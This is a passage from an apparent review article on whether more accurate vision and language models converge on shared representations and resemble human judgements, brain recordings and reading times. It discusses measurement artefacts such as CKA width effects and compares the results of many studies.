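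Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a range of visual tasks, then compared how they represented photographs of places. Models in the better-performing groups had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar. CLIP, a vision model trained on both pictures and text, matched the language models best, but further training on ImageNet classification reduced the match, so training for one accuracy score can apparently work against convergence.

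The highest overlap between language and vision models was only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance, since unrelated representations of 1,024 items would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining differences are noise or real.

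### How width and depth inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score as more similar just because they are larger. One cause is that their representation vectors are longer. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar it is in the other. If X and Y are unrelated random representations of n inputs, with vectors of length d₁ and d₂, the expected squared size of their cross-covariance is d₁d₂/(n − 1) rather than zero. The chance level of CKA therefore rises roughly in proportion to vector length divided by the number of inputs. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models they tested. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, so it doesn't depend on vector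 length.

Depth can also raise similarity scores by chance. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the best match. Two models with two layers each give four pairs, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384. The highest of thousands of chance scores will usually be above the highest of four. Because more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, the effects of width and depth can look like convergence.

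To correct for them, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with their pictures, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and again keep the highest. Repeating this many times shows what the whole procedure yields when no real correspondence exists. They take as a threshold the value that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. The corrected score is then

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

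or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 would become 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, following the original study's design. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which also compares overall geometry, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no similarity after correction. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

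Gröger and colleagues describe their "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. A correlation of 0.45 also means that the trend is weaker but still present. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the original study had found only a very weak trend with CKA. The original study's case had always depended on local neighbourhoods.

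Bangachev and colleagues propose a statistical model to explain this pattern. In it, each object has a small number of attributes, and every good network records roughly the same ones but weights them differently. Two networks might both record dogs and cats as furry, four-legged and domestic, while one gives "domestic" twice the weight. Dogs and cats share many attributes, so they stay close in both networks, but the exact distance between them differs. As evidence, the researchers extracted attribute-like features from a range of models and found that these often matched better across pictures and text than the original vectors did. They also suggest that some of the effect of width is real, because longer vectors leave more room to keep different attributes apart.

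### Does anything converge beyond the neighbourhood?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so comparing their results can't show which of these two differences matters. To get a measure that is global but ignores exact distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

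On the same 204 pairings, and with the same kind of correction, tree overlap was above chance in every case and generally rose with model size. It also tracked neighbour overlap almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. then required shared links to have similar lengths. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 39%, the local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. A stricter rule is expected to lower scores, but the rise with model size also flattened at both scales.

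Both studies therefore find that distances converge much less than relations do, but they disagree about how far the shared relations extend. The minimum spanning tree is weaker evidence of global structure than it may seem. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and the same link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours. With 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links are therefore nearest-neighbour links. This overlap between the measures may account for much of the correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues also acknowledge that the tree is only one kind of global structure.

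Neither kind of agreement is enough to determine which item people choose in an odd-one-out test. The original and stretched networks choose different items, but they have the same spanning tree, dog–cat–truck, so they would get a perfect tree score.

Architecture can also affect similarity more than performance does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments. All the predictors had the same design, but each received its pictures through a different pretrained vision network. When that network was a transformer, the predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference model usually increased during training. When it was ResNet, an older convolutional design, the overlap did not increase. In a maze task, the ResNet-based system reached its goal in 76% of trials, compared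 with 72% to 74% for three systems from the reference model's family, yet it had the lowest overlap with the reference. It did worse on most of the other tasks, where lack of ability could also explain the difference in overlap.

### From resembling each other to resembling people

Models could all converge on a representation that people don't have, so even complete convergence would not make them human-like. Most of the models in these studies learned from pictures that people took or text that people wrote, and many are transformers, so their similarity may not be due to accuracy alone. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence fits the modest reading that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself.

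Convergence does seem to extend to people in the case of colour. Huh and colleagues compared a standard map of how people perceive colours with two others, one based on which colours occur together in photographs and one taken from language models. All three had roughly the same layout. The PMI argument would predict this, though the language models had learned from text written by people who can see colour.

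Comparisons between networks and brains also provide evidence. Yamins and Nayebi point out that units in the early layers of image classifiers often respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the brain's first visual area do, although nobody trained the classifiers to do this. But they also note that networks with random weights often predict brain recordings well above chance, though usually less well than trained networks, so some of the resemblance comes from architecture. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says the extent of the correspondence between networks and brains is still controversial.

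A more direct test is whether the features that models share with each other are also the ones they share with brains and people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) split the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how consistently each one appeared across models. The widely shared dimensions mostly concerned what kind of thing an object is, while those specific to one model had more to do with low-level visual properties. The shared dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgements and the activity of cells in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

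This supports extending the argument from models to people, but only for part of each model. The model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall geometry as the shared ones. A developer who picks one accurate model therefore also gets the model-specific dimensions, which are less human-like. The study also found few widely shared dimensions in the Taskonomy models, each of which learned a single visual task. That fits the argument that training on many tasks leads to convergence, while training on one narrow task may not.

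*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people's brains share many more dimensions of activity than the few that account for most of it. These shared dimensions appear when researchers align recordings from different people. Their variances span a very wide range, and earlier methods missed most of the low-variance ones. A network could therefore match the highest-variance dimensions of human vision and still lack much of what people's brains have in common.

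## Have more accurate vision systems become more like human vision?

For several years, more accurate vision systems did become more like biological vision, at least on the measure neuroscientists relied on most, which was how well a network predicted neurons' responses. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex in monkeys. The networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons more closely than one trained to predict their responses directly. These results raised hopes that ordinary progress in AI would produce better models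 of biological vision.

At first, more accurate networks were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) cites an early analysis in which this ability had an overall correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on ImageNet, though the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

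### A turning point in monkey recordings

Linsley and colleagues (2025) examined this relationship in much more accurate networks, using three datasets. The first comes from Brain-Score, a leaderboard open to public submissions, and contains the same monkey recordings that Yamins and colleagues used. A model's score measures how well a linear fit from its best layer predicts the responses of IT neurons. Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, then fell as accuracy increased further. The trend lines describe the best predictors at each level of accuracy, not the average model.

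The second dataset shows which parts of a picture excite a neuron. Neuroscientists had recorded from two monkeys, at sites in IT cortex that respond strongly to faces, while each animal viewed 14 photographs. Each photograph appeared in many positions (256 for one monkey and 49 for the other), so that every part of it passed through the small area of the visual field that the neurons respond to. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues tried to predict the resulting maps with 135 networks, and the networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict them less well. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which labels 74.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, did as well as a ResNet that labels 84.9% correctly.

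The 2025 study extended this test to several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. The researchers measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels for a picture with several objects, because an earlier project had tested five people on it. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. More accurate networks predicted the neurons better only up to the accuracy of TResNet, a 2020 network, after which predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

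Linsley and colleagues also found that among networks less accurate than TResNet, those with higher accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. Among networks more accurate than TResNet, none of the factors they checked, including size, depth, architecture and training data, made a clear difference.

The third dataset records which parts of a picture people consider important. It shows a similar reversal and offers evidence about its cause. But the monkey data come from 14 photographs per monkey and a set of face-selective sites, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about vision, so the reversal still needs support from other recordings.

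### A plateau for neurons and a slow rise for behaviour

Public models differ from one another in many ways at once, so a trend among them may reflect changes in training methods rather than accuracy itself. To separate the two, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks. They varied the architecture, the network's size and the number of training pictures, from one per category to the whole dataset. They tested how well the networks predicted recordings of neural activity in four monkey visual areas, from the first (V1) to IT. They also compared behaviour, by testing whether the networks and primates confuse the same objects.

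Both scores have a maximum of 1. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the fitted curves are

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06).

As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the neural score levels off at 0.48 while the behavioural score keeps rising towards 1. The behavioural score rises so slowly that halving its remaining distance to 1 takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computing. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

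Behavioural scores closely tracked accuracy, but both measures depend only on outputs, so a high behavioural score does not show that a network and a person use the same evidence.

Adding pictures improved the match to the recordings more efficiently than enlarging the networks did, but the kind of picture also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the match. This fits the earlier argument that a narrow task leaves a network free to represent the world in many ways. Ordinary convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, and other designs caught up once they had enough data. Networks that learned without labels levelled off at a similar match.

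### A positive trend in human brain scans

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared 594 vision models with functional MRI (fMRI) scans of four people who had each viewed many thousands of photographs. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. More accurate models tended to resemble the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.53, so accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in likeness (0.53²). A logarithmic curve fitted the results better than a straight line, which means each further gain in accuracy brought a smaller gain in likeness.

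Shen and colleagues also followed one family of vision networks through training. The networks' similarity to the brain reached about 85% of its maximum in the first 20% of training, while their accuracy improved more gradually. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance, but the timing alone can't establish this. Any network that learns from photographs might develop general features such as edges and simple shapes early, even if being brain-like doesn't help it become accurate later. After the first 20%, further training made the networks only a little more brain-like.

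The study also includes 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The researchers gave each model a caption for each photograph and compared its internal activity with the scans of people looking at that photograph. The models' similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with their combined score on six language and reasoning tests, and at 0.66 to 0.84 with their scores on the individual tests. It correlated at 0.73 with their standing on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer.

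These correlations are much higher than the one for vision, but they are harder to interpret. Many of the 36 models belong to a few families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so they are not independent cases. The similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), so the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues found may have raised the correlation. But Shen and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour measures ranked the models in much the same way, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The people in the scanner read no captions, so the comparison concerns how models and brains represent the content of a picture and is little evidence of how either processes language.

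In the Pythia family of language models, similarity to the brain had largely levelled off after a tenth of training, when scores on two language tests were only about halfway to their final values. As with the vision networks, much of the later gain in performance came without a matching gain in similarity.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Models | Recordings | Score | Trend with accuracy or computing |
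|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues (2025) | Several hundred public networks | Electrodes in monkey IT cortex | Fitted regression from each model's best layer | Rises, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 networks trained for the study | Electrodes in four monkey visual areas | Fitted regression from a layer chosen for each area | Rises, then levels off |
| Shen and colleagues (vision) | 594 public networks | fMRI of four people | CKA without fitting, averaged over the best-matching regions | Rises by smaller and smaller amounts |

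Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers summarised their results. Suppose six models have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and brain scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. The correlation between accuracy and brain score is 0.88, even though the score falls after 70%. So a positive correlation over a wide range of models, like the one Shen and colleagues report, is compatible with a decline among the most accurate models. Straight lines, logarithmic curves and the curves that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted can't show such a decline either, because they can't rise and then fall.

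The choice of models probably explains little of the difference between Linsley's and Shen's results, because both groups took networks from the TIMM library. The studies differ much more in their recordings and scores. Electrodes pick up the activity of individual cells or small groups, while an fMRI voxel pools a great many cells and may blur differences that electrodes would detect. CKA compares a network's geometry as it stands, whereas regression reweights the network's features. Shen and colleagues divided the cortex into 180 regions and averaged each model's score over the 5% that matched it best, or nine regions, some of which might lie outside the areas that recognise objects.

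The difference between the Linsley and Gokce results, however, is more likely due to the models. Gokce and Schrimpf tested IT cortex with the same recordings as the Brain-Score comparison, but they trained their networks with standard methods, mainly on two datasets of photographs. The most accurate networks in the Linsley study came from many different teams, often using newer methods and far larger image collections. The fall may therefore result from how developers reached high accuracy rather than from high accuracy itself. Averaging over four brain areas could also have hidden a fall limited to IT.

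None of the three studies found the steady rise in similarity to the brain, up to the highest accuracies, that early results had led people to expect. Researchers still disagree about whether similarity among the most accurate networks is rising slightly, staying level or falling.

### Similarity judgements

Agreement with people's similarity judgements was even less related to accuracy. In the odd-one-out study described earlier, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models available in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement. Reweighting the models' features to fit human choices raised the correlation to 0.222, which is still weak.

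More accurate networks were much better at a different odd-one-out task, in which the broad categories of a standard image dataset determined the right answer. They had become better at grouping pictures by those categories without becoming much better at grouping them as people do.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one respect to see which choices affected agreement with people. When networks shared a training objective, changing the architecture had little effect on agreement, although it changed accuracy considerably. Adding parameters made no consistent difference to agreement either. Changing the objective while keeping the same architecture had a substantial effect.

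The choice of training objective could even make less accurate networks more human-like. Networks trained with two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched human judgments more often than networks trained with three methods that use no negative pairs, although those three gave higher ImageNet accuracy. Choosing among these networks by accuracy would therefore have selected less human-like geometry. This fits the earlier theoretical point that contrastive learning scores similarity directly.

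Training data also mattered. Once the researchers had reweighted the models' features, those trained on pictures paired with text, or on a private Google collection of about three billion pictures, did best. They matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices, compared with a ceiling of about 67%. The image–text models scored about the same as one another, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so more data of this kind seems unlikely to close the gap.

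These findings are compatible with the rising behavioural curve of Gokce and Schrimpf, because that curve concerns which objects a system confuses when naming them, while these findings concern which objects people consider alike. The best training data can also differ between measures. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated a slightly higher neural plateau for EcoSet, a photograph collection chosen to reflect the objects that matter in people's lives, than for ImageNet. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that EcoSet networks agreed less with human similarity judgements than ImageNet networks did.

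### Backgrounds, textures and watermarks

A system can gain accuracy from anything in a picture that correlates with the right label. Ships usually appear on water and leopards have spotted coats, so a network can often name the object from its background or texture without using its shape. People can also use these cues, but they tend to rely on the object itself.

Selection for accuracy could favour a cue that has nothing to do with the object. Suppose a network has to tell two equally common breeds of dog apart, and 10% of the photographs are too blurred to show the difference. A network that uses only the dog's appearance gets the clear pictures and half of the blurred ones right, so its accuracy is 95%. Now suppose a photographer's watermark appears on 80% of the pictures of the first breed and on none of the second. A second network uses the watermark whenever the dog is unclear, and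 answers "second breed" if there isn't one. It gets 80% of the blurred pictures of the first breed and all those of the second right, which is 90% of the blurred pictures, so its accuracy is 99%.

If the test pictures come from the same source, a developer will choose the second network. On photographs without watermarks it would score 95%, no better than the first. The example also suggests why networks might differ more from people at high accuracy. Once a network gets all the clear pictures right, any further improvement has to come from pictures in which the object itself gives too little information to identify it.

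The third dataset in the 2025 study tests whether something like this happens in practice. It comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a picture that would help a computer "student" recognise the object. Linsley and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each pixel would affect a network's decision, and correlated the resulting map with a map of the parts people had marked. The closest match came from a network trained on pictures altered to mislead it, a method known as adversarial training. It captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks. In the published examples, a vision transformer relied on backgrounds and watermarks that people had mostly ignored.

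This is the most direct evidence that a network can be accurate without relying on the same parts of an image as people do, though both kinds of map have limitations. The network's map shows the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole background. The human map shows what people think matters, but the regions they marked did help other people recognise the objects.

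The monkey recordings support the same conclusion. The IT neurons in the 2023 study responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces. Linsley and colleagues found that the units in an accurate ResNet that best predicted these neurons responded strongly to the background. Networks with the same kinds of architecture predicted the neurons better after being trained to match the ClickMe maps (covered in a later section). This suggests that the networks predicted the neurons poorly partly because they used different evidence.

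More accurate networks do not always rely more on such cues. Networks trained on ImageNet use texture more and shape less than people do, but Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which larger datasets, altered training pictures or adversarial training reduced this difference. Networks trained on more data also make somewhat more human-like errors. Whether further gains in accuracy make a network more human-like depends on which cues it can easily exploit in its training pictures.

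### Can the scores identify the right model?

All of these comparisons assume that a model with a higher score is more like a person or a brain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this assumption by simulating people whose vision worked exactly like one of the candidate models. They used 20 vision networks and proceeded in three steps:

1. They reweighted each network's features to fit about 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, and added enough randomness for simulated people to disagree with one another as often as real people do.
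2. They picked one network as the true model and used it to generate a new set of choices.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to those choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices left out of the fitting.

With a few thousand simulated choices, the method picked the true model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It picked the true model less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

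The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, the image–text model, often came first when a different network had generated the choices. In studies of accuracy, systematic errors could create or hide a trend across hundreds of models, whereas random errors would mostly blur it. The method also had trouble with a simpler question. In a larger set of 30 models, it correctly identified whether the true model had learned from labels, without labels or from image–text pairs 73.7% of the time.

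Flexible fitting causes this problem. When Avitan and Golan allowed less reweighting, they could identify the true model more reliably, but the networks predicted human choices less well. The problem affects the Muttenthaler study's correlation of 0.099 less than its figure of 0.222, because the 0.099 involved no reweighting. Avitan and Golan say their simulations, which covered only behaviour, can't show how serious the problem is for brain recordings. They also note that in real studies the true model, the human brain, is never among the candidates.

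In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. Models with very different designs, training data and objectives scored too similarly to tell apart. In most brain regions, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. By that standard, the models would already count as brain-like. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't fit model features to brain data, did not show the same saturation.

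The researchers therefore added a stricter test based on how brain regions relate to one another. Activity in one person's V1 closely resembles activity in another person's V1. It is somewhat less similar to activity in the other person's V2, and less similar still to activity in regions further along the visual system. A network layer that truly resembles V1 should show the same decline. Suppose that V1 in one brain has similarity scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 with V1, V2 and a face-selective region in another. A layer that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with the same three regions follows this pattern almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999). A layer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 matches V1 itself just as well but has the wrong pattern (a correlation of −0.24).

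These patterns were highly consistent from person to person, and no model reached that level of consistency. The models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn from video without labels, had the highest ordinary scores, but on the stricter test its patterns were a poor match for those of most brain regions. Under linear regression, it predicted V1 and later regions about equally well.

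Höfling and colleagues offer an explanation for the early success, though they did not test whether the patterns become more brain-like as accuracy rises. Brains and networks may both adapt to the strong regularities in natural scenes, which would give them some general visual features in common. A network would acquire more of those features as it improved from poor to fairly good. Its later gains in accuracy could come from ways of recognising objects that the brain does not use.

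## Have better language models become more human-like, and is human-made data the reason?

In vision, a network's accuracy barely predicts whether it judges similarity as people do. The link is much stronger among language models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 openly available models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* and found that models with higher scores on general tests usually made more human-like similarity judgements.

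### Similarity judgements from 77 language models

The study used 128 of the 1,854 objects from the human odd-one-out dataset described earlier. The researchers asked each model 35,000 questions, each naming one object and asking which of two others was more like it. From the answers, an algorithm placed the 128 objects in a space of 30 dimensions, so that objects the model judged similar lay close together. The researchers then rotated, scaled and shifted this map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated

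R² = 1 − (squared error that remains) / (squared variation in the human map).

A perfect match would score 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J to 0.492 for a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

These maps come from the models' answers, not from their internal vectors. Studdiford and colleagues chose this method because there is no agreed way to find the part of a model that corresponds to human knowledge of objects, and because it lets people and models take much the same test. But a model that can't follow the question will produce a poor map whatever its internal geometry.

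The study's main result is that instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of likeness. In instruction tuning, developers further train a text predictor on examples of requests and good responses. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.104 before this training and 0.459 after it. The training may have changed how the model represents objects, or it may mostly have taught the model to answer the question.

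Larger models and models trained on more text also scored higher, with correlations of 0.45 for the number of parameters and 0.33 for the amount of text. But once the researchers accounted for each model's other features, neither had a clear effect of its own, while wider internal vectors and the ability to process longer texts did. Training on images as well as text was associated with slightly lower scores, though few models had such training.

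For a few models, the researchers could measure likeness after successive stages of training:

| Model | Text prediction only | After example responses | After preferences | After checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

In the second stage, the model imitates example responses. In the third, it learns to favour the better of two responses. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, so it is the closest to training for accuracy alone. This stage barely changed how human-like one OLMo model was and undid much of the earlier gain in the other. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the large gains came from the stages in which a model learns what a good response looks like.

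### Which test scores track likeness

Human-likeness correlated best with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.74), and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects (0.71). The correlation was 0.68 for an instruction-following test, 0.61 for mathematics and only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that the task requires both broad knowledge and the ability to apply it as instructed, so tests of either should correlate with human-likeness better than tests of specialised reasoning do.

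They also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.4, expecting its high test scores to make it a rough guide to how human-like a language model can get. It has a reported score of 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with much lower scores had more human-like similarity judgements. They don't explain why. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for only 55% of the variation, so some exceptions are expected. Likeness may also level off or fall among the most capable models, as several measures did in vision. Or the training that raises reasoning scores may do little to make similarity judgements more human-like, which would fit the last column of the table. The test could also be at fault, because the people judged pictures and the models judged words. One very capable model, whose developer has not published its design, is not enough to choose between these explanations.

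The result is more puzzling because FastText, a much smaller and older system, can't answer exam questions but produced vectors that matched the human map notably well. It gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear around it, so much of the human geometry can be recovered from simple statistics of which words people use together.

Du, Fu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from a language model and from a model that also takes images, covering all 1,854 objects. They could summarise the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which had a recognisable meaning, such as "animal" or "food". The resulting maps grouped objects much as people do and corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to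 bodies, faces and places. This is good evidence that such models can have partly human-like geometry, but a study of so few models can't show whether models become more human-like as they become more accurate.

Language models look less human-like in a finer comparison. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) used data from classic psychology experiments in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories and rated how typical each item was. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers grouped the items by the models' vectors and compared the groups with the human categories. The models recovered the broad categories well above chance, but their vectors reflected typicality only weakly. BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, matched the human categories better than some far larger models.

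Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by adding two quantities. The first is the information needed to say which category an item belongs to, which is 1 bit for four items in two equal groups and 2 bits for four items in four groups. The second is the spread of the items within each group. Using fewer groups lowers the first quantity and usually raises the second. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories, which the researchers take as a sign that models favour compression while people keep distinctions that are useful in other ways. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the method that formed their groups minimises spread.

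### Brain recordings

Studies of brain activity also showed a positive trend at first. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with fMRI scans using RSA and found that larger models and those trained on more text resembled the brain more. The 36 language models in the study by Shen and colleagues showed a similar trend. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that models tend to resemble the brain more as their size and performance increase. Most of these studies used neural predictivity, and one found that it rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size brought the same gain.

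But larger models also have longer internal vectors, which give a regression more numbers to work with. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) compared models whose vectors ranged from 768 to 9,216 numbers. Larger trained models predicted reading times and brain scans better on most datasets, which is the usual result. Larger untrained models also predicted better than smaller untrained ones on most datasets, even though their weights were still random and they had learned nothing about language.

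Training's contribution, measured as the difference between a trained model and an untrained version of the same model, shrank as models grew and reached zero on most datasets at a few billion parameters. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues describe controlled for vector length by selecting the same number of units from every model, and found no change with size. The results differ on whether larger models are worse, but neither supports the claim that they are better.

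Other recent work finds that the gains from scale level off early. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of 112 speakers of English, Chinese or French and found no systematic gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

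Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Most compression methods made it harder to recover information about grammar and discourse from the models' internal vectors, but hardly changed the models' neural predictivity. A model can therefore lose some linguistic ability without becoming much less "brain-like" on this measure.

The amount of training has a similar effect to size. One study in the López-Cardona review found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, predicted brain activity nearly as well as the best models trained on billions of words. Further training made models better at predicting text, but not at predicting brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes another study that followed models through 300 billion tokens of training. Their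 likeness to the brain peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. This likeness was more closely related to the models' command of grammar than to their ability to use language for other purposes, such as reasoning.

Even a high score may have an uninteresting cause. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models trained only on text that could predict activity in brain areas that process the sounds of speech. When Toneva's team removed information about word length from the models' vectors, the models could no longer predict that activity. The models had been tracking word length while the brain areas tracked sounds, and the two are correlated because longer written words usually have more sounds.

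### Reading times

People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the model's probabilities are similar to readers' expectations, its surprisals should help predict how long people spend on each word.

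Until about 2020, models that were better at predicting text also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. In one, 181 people read stories by pressing a key to reveal each word, and in the other, ten people read newspaper editorials while a device tracked their eyes. Oh and Schuler measured how much each model's surprisals improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used factors such as word length and position. In all three families, each larger model helped less than the one before.

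The larger models' surprisals were too low for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who has never learned the answer will slow down at "Tupelo", but the fact probably appears many times in a large model's training data, so the model gives the word a high probability. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found the same pattern in four model families, and the mismatch grew most on the rarest words.

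Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is less than 1% of the 300 billion that the Pythia models trained on. Up to that point, better prediction of text went with a better fit to reading times, but afterwards it went with a worse one. Oh and Linzen note that an English-speaking child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. They also blame the worse fit on the models' nearly perfect memory of earlier parts of a text.

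Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that the problem lies partly in what reading times measure. People usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which is probably too short for the full meaning of the preceding text to influence their eye movements. Simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word, may matter more. In their data, these two statistics predicted reading times better than statistics about longer sequences did. The Pythia models also fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled such short-range statistics. On this view, a large model's mismatch with people's eye movements could overstate how much its understanding differs from theirs.

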